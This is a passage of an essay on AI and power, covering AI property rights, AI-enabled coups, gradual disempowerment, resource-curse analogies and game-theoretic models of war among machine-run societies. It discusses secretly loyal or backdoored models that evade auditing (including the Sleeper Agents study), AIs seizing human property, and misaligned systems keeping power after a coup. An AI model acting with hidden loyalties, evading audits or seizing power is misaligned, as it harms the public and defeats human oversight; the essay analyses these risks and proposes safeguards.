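Mossakowski and Grass find surrender too pessimistic. They object that a game with one move each is too simple, because people could show an AI over many years that they are willing to cooperate. They also consider a Berge equilibrium, in which each side chooses what is best for the other. This would produce peace even in Salib and Goldstein's original game, but each side would have to understand the other's aims, believe in its goodwill and be able to detect betrayal. They say that current AI development meets none of these conditions. They also suggest shared signals, such as a publicly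 negotiated constitution, that tell both sides what to expect. Such signals could help a great deal in an assurance game, where each side wants peace if the other does, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Whether machines would respect human property

People who can't work might still live on what they own. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson compared choosing a future with far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer the locals, so they mostly need the locals to respect their savings. Hanson thought people could have a long and prosperous future if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws they used with people.

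AXRP's *48* (2026), a podcast interview with Guive Assadi, describes how this might come about. For a few decades, AIs are smarter than people in some ways and dumber in others, so they have to work with people and join the human property system. Later, AIs do nearly all the work, while people live on income from land and companies and buy what the AIs make.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that this system could restrain even an AI that cared only about paperclips. It could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips. It would like to own the world, but a revolution might fail. If it owned 1% of everything, it would need a better than 1% chance of winning the rest to make the gamble worthwhile, and among a hundred equally strong AIs a lone rebel's chance might well be lower. Assadi also thinks that the right to wages would give companies a stronger reason to align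 their AIs, because an AI that controlled its own wages would repay the cost of its training only if it wanted to. He makes an exception for AIs that want to hurt people for its own sake, since bargaining with them probably wouldn't work.

But AIs could rob people without overthrowing the whole system, by respecting each other's property and taking only what belongs to humans, who can't hit back. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this objection to relying on the machines' own laws. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen doesn't get a reputation as a thief, and other farmers still trade with him. AIs might likewise see no connection between robbing people and robbing each other. They might be able to inspect each other's minds for dishonesty, or jointly build a new AI that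 they all trusted. People couldn't take part in such arrangements, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a swindle.

The supplement also describes a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the important decisions. It is easy to predict that the mice wouldn't stay in charge, even though nobody could predict exactly how the humans would take over. And if a single AI defeats its rivals, or several merge into one, it won't need property rules. Hanson's argument therefore gives no reason to expect people to be safe under a lone ruler like the one in Thompson's third case.

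The comparison with hens is slightly unfair, because hens have never owned shares or signed contracts. If the same registers and courts had recorded and protected human and machine property for decades, AIs that wanted to seize human property would have to agree on exactly whose property no longer counted. An AI that owned a company jointly with people might lose from the seizure, and other AIs might wonder whether they would be next. Retired people today are safe partly because the young expect to grow old. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it could have a similar reason to protect owners who are no longer useful, although it might instead upgrade itself or settle on a rule that protected only machines.

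Some historical evidence supports the pessimists. The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney (1994) studied how white settlers in North America acquired land from Native Americans. Early on, when fighting was expensive for the settlers, they often negotiated and paid for land. Once the United States had a standing army, they turned to force more often. The settlers went on respecting one another's property, and taking Native land didn't cause their legal system to collapse, so a legal system can evidently work well for the strong while excluding the weak.

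How much people own would probably matter too. If they owned nearly everything, as they do now, taking it would be very tempting. But if machine-owned wealth grew by 10% a year and human-owned wealth by 5%, the human share would eventually halve about every 15 years. If it fell to a thousandth of an economy that had grown a millionfold, people would on average be about a thousand times richer than today, and most AIs might not think the human share worth a fight. An AI with unlimited wants might still fight for it, though, and a small share of the wealth could include a large share of the Earth's surface.

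People could also lose control without anyone breaking the law. A reader replying to Dwarkesh's *Give AIs a stake in the future* argues that owning capital won't prevent this. People would find it hard to own a share of everything that might become valuable, and even if they kept a disproportionate influence over the state, a culture shaped mostly by AIs could persuade them to give it up. Tegmark had a similar worry about people who sell their land for a life of luxury.

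Secure property rights also don't help people who own nothing. Even if the machines honoured every human property claim, the owners of the largest AI companies could end up with most of the wealth that humans held, and everyone else would depend on their generosity or on taxes that the machines agreed to collect.

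## How a small group could capture the machines

Machines that obey humans and respect their property could still serve a tyrant, because somebody has to give them their orders.

### Why rulers have needed so many people

Seizing power has always taken a lot of help. In March 1920 a brigade of nationalist soldiers marched into Berlin and declared a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. The army's commanders declined to fire on them, so the elected government fled. Kapp gave up after four days because workers across the country went on strike, officials ignored his orders, and the central bank refused to give him money.

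Established rulers depend on such people too. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists built a theory on this dependence in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Their "selectorate" is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler, and their "winning coalition" is the people whose support he can't do without. In a democracy, the selectorate is all the voters and the winning coalition is roughly half of them. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be millions of party members, but the ruler needs the support of only a few hundred generals and party bosses.

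A ruler can please his coalition with private rewards, such as money and villas, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as honest courts and clean water. Suppose one unit spent on public goods is worth *b* to each citizen. The same unit divided among a coalition of *W* people gives each of them 1/*W*, so private rewards are the cheaper way to please them when

1/*W* > *b*, which simplifies to *W* < 1/*b*.

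If *b* is 0.01, the ruler bribes a coalition of fewer than 100 people and builds courts for a larger one. In the full theory, he does some of both and shifts towards public goods as the coalition grows. He makes this shift only because he wants to stay in power.

A small coalition is also cheaper to keep loyal. If a ruler needs 1,000 supporters out of a million eligible people, and a challenger would pick his own supporters at random, then anyone who defects has a 0.1% chance of a place in the new coalition, compared with about 50% in a democracy. A dictator's supporters therefore have more to lose by changing sides, so he can pay them less.

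Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that countries with larger coalitions were better governed in many ways. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that much of this evidence disappears once one properly adjusts for how democratic each country is, so coalition size may matter less than the theory claims. But the basic observation that no ruler can do everything himself doesn't depend on those statistics.

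The theory treats the size of the coalition a ruler needs as set by a country's institutions, but machines could shrink it too. A ruler who relies on human soldiers has to keep enough of them willing to fight, even against their own neighbours, while one with robot soldiers needs only the people who can command, repair or reprogram the robots. Fifty engineers might replace an army, and they would have power over the ruler, like the Roman guards who murdered an emperor in 193 and auctioned off his throne. If machines could also maintain each other, the ruler wouldn't need the engineers either.

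A plot with fewer accomplices is also easier to hide. If each accomplice has a 2% chance of exposing it, a plot with 100 accomplices has a 13% chance of staying secret, while a plot with five has a 90% chance.

Human disobedience doesn't always protect democracy. Kapp got into Berlin because the army wouldn't defend the government, and many coups begin with soldiers who turn against their lawful superiors. An army of machines that always obeyed the elected government would prevent such coups, but it would also remove the kind of resistance that stopped Kapp, which people would need if an elected leader decided to stay in power forever.

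### How a coup with AI could work

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe three ways advanced AI could let a few people seize a country. They worry mainly about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also listed AI companies among those who might seize power in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

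The simplest way for a small group to take control is to replace people with machines that are loyal to one person. A president who orders something illegal today may face resignations, leaks and refusals, and it takes years to train new officers and officials. If he could copy an AI system that does the same work and follows his instructions, each resignation would strengthen his control by letting him fill another post with a system that obeys him. He wouldn't need to announce a plan, because each replacement might look like a sensible way to save money.

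Someone with enough access to an AI system's training might also make it secretly loyal to him, so that it works normally for its users but favours him at decisive moments. If the army, police and courts, which are supposed to check each other, all bought systems from the same company, he could influence all three at once. The loyalty might even spread to later systems if AIs did most of the work of designing their successors, as they do in Asimov's story.

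Hidden behaviour of this sort is hard to find by testing. If it appears in one situation out of a million, an auditor who tries 10,000 situations at random has a 1% chance of seeing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. The usual safety training didn't remove this behaviour, and one method taught the models to hide it better.

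Auditors can do better if they have more access. In a 2025 experiment led by Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic, four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model without knowing what it was. Three teams found it using the model's internal workings and training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed. Researchers had planted the hidden behaviour in both experiments, so the results are limited evidence of how well auditors would do against a plotter who had much more time and money.

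The third danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* is exclusive access to the best systems. A few people inside a company or a government might have much better AI than anyone else for planning, cyberattacks or designing weapons. AI can also speed up AI research, which could turn a short lead into a long one. If the relevant capability doubles every four months, a group eight months ahead of its nearest rival has four times as much of it, and a group twelve months ahead has eight times as much.

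Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards against each of these. Developers and governments should agree on rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup, and systems in government and the army should obey the law instead of one leader. Independent experts should examine AI systems for hidden loyalties, and companies should protect their models from tampering, including by their own senior staff. Several groups that can check each other should have access to the most powerful capabilities, and the public should know roughly what those capabilities are.

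If a company releases an AI system that could help terrorists, it gives them a weapon, but keeping the system secret gives the company's own leaders an advantage over everyone else. Giving access to a legislature, a court and a few rival companies would be a compromise, but someone would have to decide which groups count as independent.

By late 2026 the main checks that the American government had arranged with leading AI developers were voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord creates no new legal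 requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) adds that in June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have their board committees meet by that date too. These measures mostly concern models that do something their makers didn't intend. An auditor might notice a hidden loyalty in a model, but none of the four layers deals specifically with an executive who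 misuses his own company's models.

### Losing control without a coup

People could also lose control of their society without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well mainly because these systems needed human work to function. It argues that this need matters more than the ways people deliberately steer the systems, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

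For over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to workers, and consumer spending now makes up about 70% of output. Companies make things for ordinary people because those people have wages to spend. If machines do the work, the wages stop, and companies will serve whoever still has money. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one whose AI makes decisions faster, so even owners who prefer human managers have a reason to replace them.

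States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, and police officers can refuse an order they find outrageous. Machines could do the work of all these people. They could also draft and interpret the laws, which might become so complicated that nobody could use them without a machine's help. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

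Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, or with their society when it lost out to other societies. Kulveit and colleagues worry that an ideology that spread among AIs could survive no matter how badly it harmed people.

The result might be comfortable at first. People could become richer every year while their influence shrank, and a growing economy would make that loss easy to miss. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which can use modern technology to produce more elaborate art than ever but have little influence over the states they live in. In a worse outcome, machines would outbid people for land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities, even though entertainment was almost free.

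Taxing the machines and giving everyone an income would keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also make the government less dependent on its citizens and the citizens more dependent on the government. A government that gets its revenue from workers loses money if it makes them stop working. If its revenue comes from machines instead and it pays everyone an allowance, it can threaten to cut people off.

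*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which people slowly lose power for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption. If millions of people lost their incomes, strikes, riots or a collapse in consumer spending might halt the investment that AI development needs. This would be more likely if people lost their jobs before robots could run power stations and police the streets. If the change came slowly, or people received a generous allowance, there might be no crisis to interrupt it.

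In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) suggests that AI might create a superabundant world with more freedom than ever. He also describes a tail risk (an unlikely but terrible outcome) that AI might concentrate the global economy so much that democratic institutions break. People could then gradually lose influence until a few owners are in charge, or until machines follow no human's orders. This loss of influence would also make a sudden coup easier, because a plotter would need fewer people to cooperate.

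### The comparison with oil

Political scientists use the term "rentier states" for countries that get much of their income from something other than their citizens' work, in many cases oil. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could give governments and companies similar incentives. They say powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money or affect who stays in power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI brought in the money instead, the government would lose that financial reason to build them.

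This argument doesn't require machines to be better at everything. Parents may always prefer a human teacher, for example. Drago and Laine reply that this preference won't help if no one has a financial reason to fund the school and the parents can't afford it themselves. They also expect competition to discourage generosity, since a country that taxes AI companies to support its people may fall behind one that doesn't.

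Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In their view, similar shares from AI companies elsewhere would be a sign that the curse had begun.

The idea that easy riches can harm a country is old. Ross's *Politics of the resource curse* quotes David Ricardo's 1817 observation that Spain and Portugal had the gold and silver mines but were among the poorest countries in Europe. The modern version dates from 1970, when the economist Hossein Mahdavy, studying Iran, pointed out that a government with oil money doesn't have to tax its citizens, so it can do without their consent, buy off its critics and pay for police to suppress the rest. Later writers called this "no representation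 without taxation", reversing the American revolutionary slogan.

Hundreds of studies have since linked oil to dictatorship, but Smith and Waldner show in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the evidence is much weaker than the number of studies suggests. The studies use different definitions and methods, many of the early ones measured oil wealth badly, and some careful studies find no effect or even a benefit. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. African producers mostly made some progress toward democracy and then stalled, and those in Southeast Asia have split between democracy and dictatorship.

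Smith and Waldner conclude that any oil curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there, the statistics may mislead, because some of these countries are tiny and might not have survived as separate states without oil. If small monarchies with oil survive while similar ones without it are absorbed by their neighbours, oil will seem to cause monarchy. When Smith and Waldner correct for this, they no longer find a curse.

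There are also many exceptions outside Arabia. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite their oil. Oil money arguably helped pay for decades of democracy in Venezuela, although that democracy later collapsed. Norway was already a democracy with good institutions when it discovered oil.

Some oil-rich dictators treat their people much better than others. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, the number of children who died young fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle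 kept the money.

Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers face. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over. If Omanis got hospitals because their ruler feared a revolt, then in a society run by machines, a ruler whose robot army could crush any revolt might not bother to build them.

But abundance would make it cheaper to keep people comfortable. Suppose a ruler cares only about his income and can prevent a revolt by giving everyone a comfortable life. If that costs 20% of the country's output, he will pay when the chance of a successful revolt is above 20%. If machines have made the country so rich that it costs only 0.1%, he will pay when the chance is above 0.1%. A very small threat of revolt might therefore be enough to secure people's comfort. The same threat would do much less to secure their right to vote,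 because voters could remove him.

These exceptions are a good reason to doubt that money from machines will inevitably destroy democracy. But oil states test only part of the argument, because even the richest of them need people. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues, but strikes in the oil industry cut them off in late 1978, and he lost the country after his army stopped fighting for the monarchy. With machines to pump the oil and guard the palace, he would have been much harder to overthrow. Norway's experience suggests that it helps to have strong institutions before the money arrives, but Norwegian governments have always needed Norwegian workers and soldiers.

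### Who could stop a takeover

Generals, judges, legislators and business leaders have strong reasons to resist a would-be dictator, because they would lose their influence if one person controlled the machines. They are also better placed than ordinary citizens to notice a plot. This helps only if they notice in time, still control something the plotter needs, and prefer the present arrangement to a share of what the plotter would gain. Suppose an executive owns 2% of a country's wealth, and a plotter offers her 10% if the coup succeeds. If the coup has a 50% chance of success and failure would leave her with nothing, the offer is worth 5% on average. She would accept if she always wants more and refuse if she is satisfied with her 2%, but the plotter can keep making offers until enough people accept.

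Several independent AI developers might also keep each other in check. If one tried to seize power, the others could use their own machines to expose or resist it. This assumes that the developers are similarly strong, that the others would act together and that their systems don't share a hidden flaw. Suppose one developer has half of all computing power and four rivals have an eighth each, and that their chances in a fight follow the same formula as before, with a decisiveness *m* of 3. If the rivals fight separately, the leader has a 94% chance of beating them all. If they pool their strength from the start, its chance is only 50%. The rivals would therefore need to agree in advance on what counts as an attempt to seize power. A government that merged all the developers into one national project would remove this check.

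Perhaps machines could be trained to refuse unlawful orders. This could be a better safeguard than human conscience, since soldiers sometimes obey terrible orders and a well-trained machine might never do so. But some human soldiers will refuse an order even if most obey, whereas copies of the same system will usually all make the same decision. The outcome therefore depends on how the developers trained the system and on who can retrain it. A plotter could also build a second system that doesn't refuse such orders.

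The law isn't always a good guide for machines. In March 1933 the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws without it, after his supporters had imprisoned or intimidated many of its members. A machine that obeyed the latest law might have served him from then on. Under a better rule, machines would refuse to help with any attempt to abolish elections or silence the courts, even a formally legal one. People would then have to trust the machines to recognise such an attempt. If the machines were wrong, they might paralyse a legitimate government during a real emergency, and people might have no way to overrule them.

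A plotter also has to trust his machines. One commenter in an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that anyone who seizes power with AI makes it easy for misaligned systems to keep that power for themselves, because he can't easily use humans to control the AI during the coup. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one would go ahead, and the rest of society would share the consequences. The same plot could therefore put either a human dictator or a misaligned AI in charge, and either might be very hard to remove.

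Voters still have plenty of leverage because employers need workers, governments need taxes, and armies need recruits. In a democracy, they could use it now to decide who may command the machines and who should own them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on what AI may decide or own, as well as AI delegates that would represent each person's interests and keep up with machine politics. They add that a country adopting strict limits alone might lose ground to countries that didn't, so voters would need some cooperation abroad.

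Voters would also need more than a government's promise to look after them for ever, because even if the promise is sincere, nothing forces the government or its successors to keep it once they no longer need their citizens. A written constitution has the same weakness if one person commands all the machines that enforce it. It would be safer to divide command of the machines, so that no order to use force worked without the approval of several elected bodies, each with its own machines and its own engineers to check them. The bodies could still conspire, but no single leader could cancel the arrangement. Voters would have to insist on this division before their work stopped mattering, and they might see no reason to hurry if they were getting richer every year.

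## When peace between rival machine-run societies holds

Even if a country divides command of its machines carefully, its neighbours may have machines too, and no court or police force has authority over them all. Political scientists call this anarchy, meaning only that the rivals have no common ruler. Hirshleifer's examples include gold miners and claim jumpers in California, gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago and male elephant seals, and he points out that such rivals can settle into a stable order. In his model, that order lasts only if fighting isn't too decisive and every party's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

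### How a small lead grows or shrinks

Suppose North and South divide a pool of resources every year according to how hard they fought the year before. As in the guns-and-butter model, the ratio of their shares equals the ratio of their fighting efforts raised to the power *m*. If both put the same fraction of their resources into fighting, a side with 10% more resources makes 10% more effort. So if *r* is this year's ratio of resources, next year's ratio is *r*ᵐ. The table shows how a lead of 1.1 to 1 changes over time.

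| Year | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.10 | 4.59 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 21.1 |

In this calculation, the weaker side catches up when *m* is below 1, but when *m* is above 1, a lead that hardly matters in the first year amounts to conquest by the fifth.

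Equally warlike neighbours are a special case, however. If North puts twice as large a fraction of its resources into fighting as South does, the ratio of their resources stops changing when

*r* = (2*r*)ᵐ, which simplifies to *r* = 2^(*m*/(1 − *m*)).

North then ends up with twice South's resources if *m* is 0.5, 16 times as much if *m* is 0.8, and 512 times as much if *m* is 0.9. The order is stable in all three cases, but when *m* is close to the turning point, South, the more peaceful side, is left with almost nothing unless it arms as heavily as North.

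If South's minimum income, the amount it needs to keep its people and machines going, is 5% of the pool, it just survives at 16 to 1 and collapses long before 512 to 1. Abundance helps, because if the pool grows a thousandfold and South's needs stay the same, even a 513th of the new pool is about twice the whole of the old one. But growth doesn't lower *m*, and South's needs will rise if its digital minds keep copying themselves.

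When anarchy breaks down, it may well give way to rule by the strongest. Papazyan (2026) models a society in which lineages build up power, which improves their chances of winning later conflicts over resources. In large societies where nothing checks this competition, power and resources generally end up with a few lineages. The model concerns lineages within one society, but states that can use their winnings to build more weapons could accumulate power in much the same way.

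### Whether better weapons would help the attacker

It's hard to guess what *m* would be for the weapons of a superintelligence. Some features of a machine-run society should make conquest more decisive. An invader who takes over a human country has to govern people who resent him, whereas one who captures robot factories might only have to install his own software and restart them. Machines of the same design also share weaknesses, so finding one flaw could let an attacker compromise thousands of them. On the other hand, a lead in some weapons is of little use. A country with 1,100 nuclear warheads has little advantage over one with 1,000 if a hundred would ruin either of them.

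The formula may also be wrong. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares it with another one, in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of the ratio. Suppose that, under this second formula, a lead of 10 units of effort gives a 73% chance of winning. If both sides' efforts then grow tenfold, from 20 against 10 to 200 against 100, the stronger side's chance rises to more than 99.9%. Under the ratio formula with *m* = 1, it would stay at 67%. So if success depends on the difference, growth can make war more decisive even without better weapons.

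Growth could also help the defender. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how an attacker's prospects change when both sides invest more. (This is Ben Garfinkel, not the Michelle Garfinkel who wrote about guns and butter with Skaperdas.) One of their models describes the invasion of a border with ten points where an invader might attack. No more than one division can fight at any of them. Defenders have cover, so an invader loses two divisions for each one it destroys. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the invader crowds as many troops as it can into a few places. The model gives these results when both sides have the same number of divisions.

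| Divisions on each side | Defending divisions at each point | Invading divisions that break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

At first, larger armies help the invader, who has more troops to send through gaps in the line. As the armies grow further, the defender can fill those gaps, and by five divisions no invaders get through. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the Maginot Line, which France didn't extend along its border with Belgium, apparently in large part because of the cost. Germany attacked through the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the war would plausibly have gone better for the defence if both countries had had twice the resources.

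They find the same pattern in computer security. Suppose a country's software contains 100 unknown flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find some of them at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. The attacker can expect 9 usable flaws if each side finds 10, 25 if each finds 50, and 9 again if each finds 90. If both find all 100, the attacker has none. Attackers and defenders with similar tools would tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender further.

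The best argument for expecting peace among highly advanced societies is that larger investments may eventually favour the defence, because superintelligent machines could presumably search almost all of their own code and guard almost every stretch of border. But the software model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and a society of machines would write new programs all the time. The defender wins in the long run only if it finds flaws faster than it makes them. The argument may also fail for some forms of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe think larger investments may eventually favour the defence against swarms of drones, but probably not against missiles. An attacker can aim as many missiles as it likes at one city, for example, and the defender has to stop all of them.

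Even if defence eventually gains the advantage, the world has to get through the period before it does. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states fare worst when attackers have a moderate advantage. If defence is strong, a small army is enough to deter an attack. If attack is very strong, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. With a moderate attacking advantage, states have to pay for huge armies to keep the peace, and any war they fight is large. A world whose machines are still improving could stay in this middle range for a long time.

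None of these models covers the advantage of striking first, which Garfinkel and Dafoe deliberately set aside. An attacker may be able to break through a border that no army could breach in open battle by first disabling the defenders' computers.

### Why rivals fight when a bargain would be cheaper

An attack that would succeed may still be a bad idea, because the attacker could perhaps get as much by negotiating. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the observation that war brings losses to everyone. Both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the spoils a war would produce, and so avoid those losses.

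Suppose North and South both claim a territory. North has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war, and the war would cost each side the equivalent of a tenth of the territory. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 of the territory to North and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to South. Both are better off than at war with any agreement that gives North between 50% and 70%. More generally, if *p* is North's chance of winning and war costs North *c*ₙ and South *c*ₛ, both prefer peace whenever North's share lies between *p* − *c*ₙ and *p* + *c*ₛ. Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide the territory finely and that neither enjoys gambling.

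The losses from war in this calculation are relative to the value of the territory. If neither side wants the territory much, the losses from even a small war are large by comparison, so rivals with satiable wants have plenty of room to agree. Robot soldiers and self-repairing factories narrow that room by reducing the losses. If each side's losses equal only 1% of the territory's value, North's share has to lie between 59% and 61%, so a deal is still possible but a small mistake is enough to miss it.

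Fearon thinks states often fail to reach a deal that exists because they know too little about each other and have good reasons to lie. Suppose North believes it has a 60% chance of winning a war, while South, which has a secret weapon, believes its own chance is 70%. If North won't accept less than 50% of the territory and South won't accept less than 60%, their demands add up to 110%, and no division can satisfy both.

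South could reveal the weapon, but that might let North prepare for it. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how good its own untested army was. It was willing to compromise, but saying that its army was excellent wouldn't have convinced Russia, since a weak Japan would have said the same. Germany's leaders similarly dismissed Russian warnings in July 1914 as bluster. A state can make its warnings more convincing by doing something a bluffer wouldn't dare to do, such as mobilising its army, but that can bring war closer.

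A state may even risk war knowingly. Suppose North can seize part of the territory, and South must then accept the loss or fight. North doesn't know whether a war would do South damage equal to 5% or 30% of the territory's value, and thinks both equally likely. If North takes 65%, South will accept it either way. If North takes 90%, South will accept it only if the damage from war would be 30%. Taking 90% therefore gives North an even chance of keeping that 90% and an even chance of a war worth 50% to it, for an average of 70%. That is more than 65%, so North takes 90% despite the 50% chance of war.

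Superintelligent administrators would avoid some of these mistakes. Two machines with the same evidence should reach about the same estimate of who would win, without the national pride or flattering advisers that have misled human leaders. But their secrets may be harder to share. Tanks can be counted from satellite images, but a country's most important weapon might be a program that nobody outside has seen, or a list of flaws in its rival's software. If the country reveals such a flaw to prove its strength, the rival can fix it. Machines that could safely inspect each other's code would have a way to solve this problem that Japan lacked.

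*War or peace?* presents a model in which the parties know little about each other and adjust their behaviour as they gain experience. Depending on where they start, they may end in general peace or general war. Even a small percentage of parties bent on dominating the others can gradually draw everyone into war, because those who would have preferred peace learn to imitate the aggressors. Machine administrators that understood this process could deal with the aggressors together instead of imitating them, but administrators that merely learned faster than people would probably reach war sooner.

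#### Promises that a stronger rival won't keep

Perfect information wouldn't help keep the peace when one side is about to become much stronger. Suppose North and South dispute a territory that yields one unit of goods a year, and both have a discount factor of 0.9, so owning it forever is worth 10. A war would permanently decide who owns it, and each side would lose 1 by fighting. North has a 60% chance of winning this year, but South is building better machines, and from next year North's chance will be only 20%.

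War now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to North and 3 to South. Both would prefer to share the territory permanently, with 55% going to North, which would be worth 5.5 to North and 4.5 to South. But from next year South could get 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 by fighting, so it would refuse any arrangement that left North with more than 3. If North waits, it can therefore get at most everything this year and 3 from next year on, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 today. That is less than the 5 it gets from war now, so North attacks at once, although neither side is mistaken about anything and both know of a better deal.

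Fearon calls this a commitment problem, since South can't bind itself to be generous once it is strong. Whether peace holds depends on how much power shifts before the sides can renegotiate. If North's chance of winning were going to fall only from 60% to 55%, South could keep the peace by giving North this year's whole harvest, even if South drove the hardest possible bargain from then on.

Superintelligence would probably make this problem worse. Armies and industries have usually taken years or decades to build, but a society that develops a better AI could install it in an afternoon on every machine it owns. It would have very little time to offer concessions to a rival that saw this coming, and the rival might attack its computers first.

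In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) applies game theory to such a race between the United States and China. In his simplest game, the two countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The rivalry gets worse when he adds repeated rounds of play, the option of a pre-emptive strike or the prospect of "wonder weapons". Cooperation becomes possible once he includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or misaligned AI.

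Repeated interaction may do harm when rival societies are in a race. It keeps the peace only if a raider must later face its victim on similar terms, and a society that gets far enough ahead may never have to.

Fearon attributes pre-emptive war to a commitment problem too. Suppose two equal rivals would each have an 80% chance of winning if they struck first, and war costs each of them a tenth of the prize. Each can expect 70% of the prize from striking first, so each would need at least 70% to stay at peace, and no agreement can give out 140%. At this cost of war, peace is impossible whenever the first to strike has more than a 60% chance of winning. A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because each side would be just as tempted to strike after signing it. Spreading computers and weapons across many hidden sites might solve it, because the side that was attacked could still fight.

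#### Prizes that nobody can divide

The last obstacle Fearon considers is that some prizes are hard to split. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne, and no one proposed that the candidates take turns. Fearon finds this the least convincing of his explanations for war, because rivals can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. They can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to divide construction contracts without a war. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are really another commitment problem. A lottery can give both sides the same odds as a war without the fighting, but only if the loser accepts the result.

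Machines might be good at finding compromises that humans miss. Abundance makes it easy to offer goods as compensation, but a society that already has all the goods it wants won't give up a holy city for more of them. The largest prize, supreme power, may be hard to share even in principle, because what Bostrom calls a singleton is by definition the only decision-making agency at the highest level. Several societies could build a singleton jointly, but each would have to trust it not to favor the others later.

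### Whether space makes conquest harder

All these examples have neighbours fighting over land. Banks thought that moving into space would change the balance. On a planet, a state can surround a rebellious district and starve it out. A ship or habitat in space has to be nearly self-sufficient, and it may be able to leave, so a distant government has little hold over it. The government could destroy it, but would then lose everything it might have gained, and killing rebels tends to create more of them. Banks concluded that existing states and corporations couldn't keep control for long once many people lived in space. Habitats would deal with each other freely and casually, while the shared danger inside each one would make people look after one another.

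He admits that the rulers might win at first, perhaps many times, but argues that the rebels need to succeed only once. If each of thirty rebellions has a 5% chance of succeeding, there is a 79% chance that at least one does. But the same calculation works against the rebels afterwards, because an empire needs only one successful attack to retake a free habitat.

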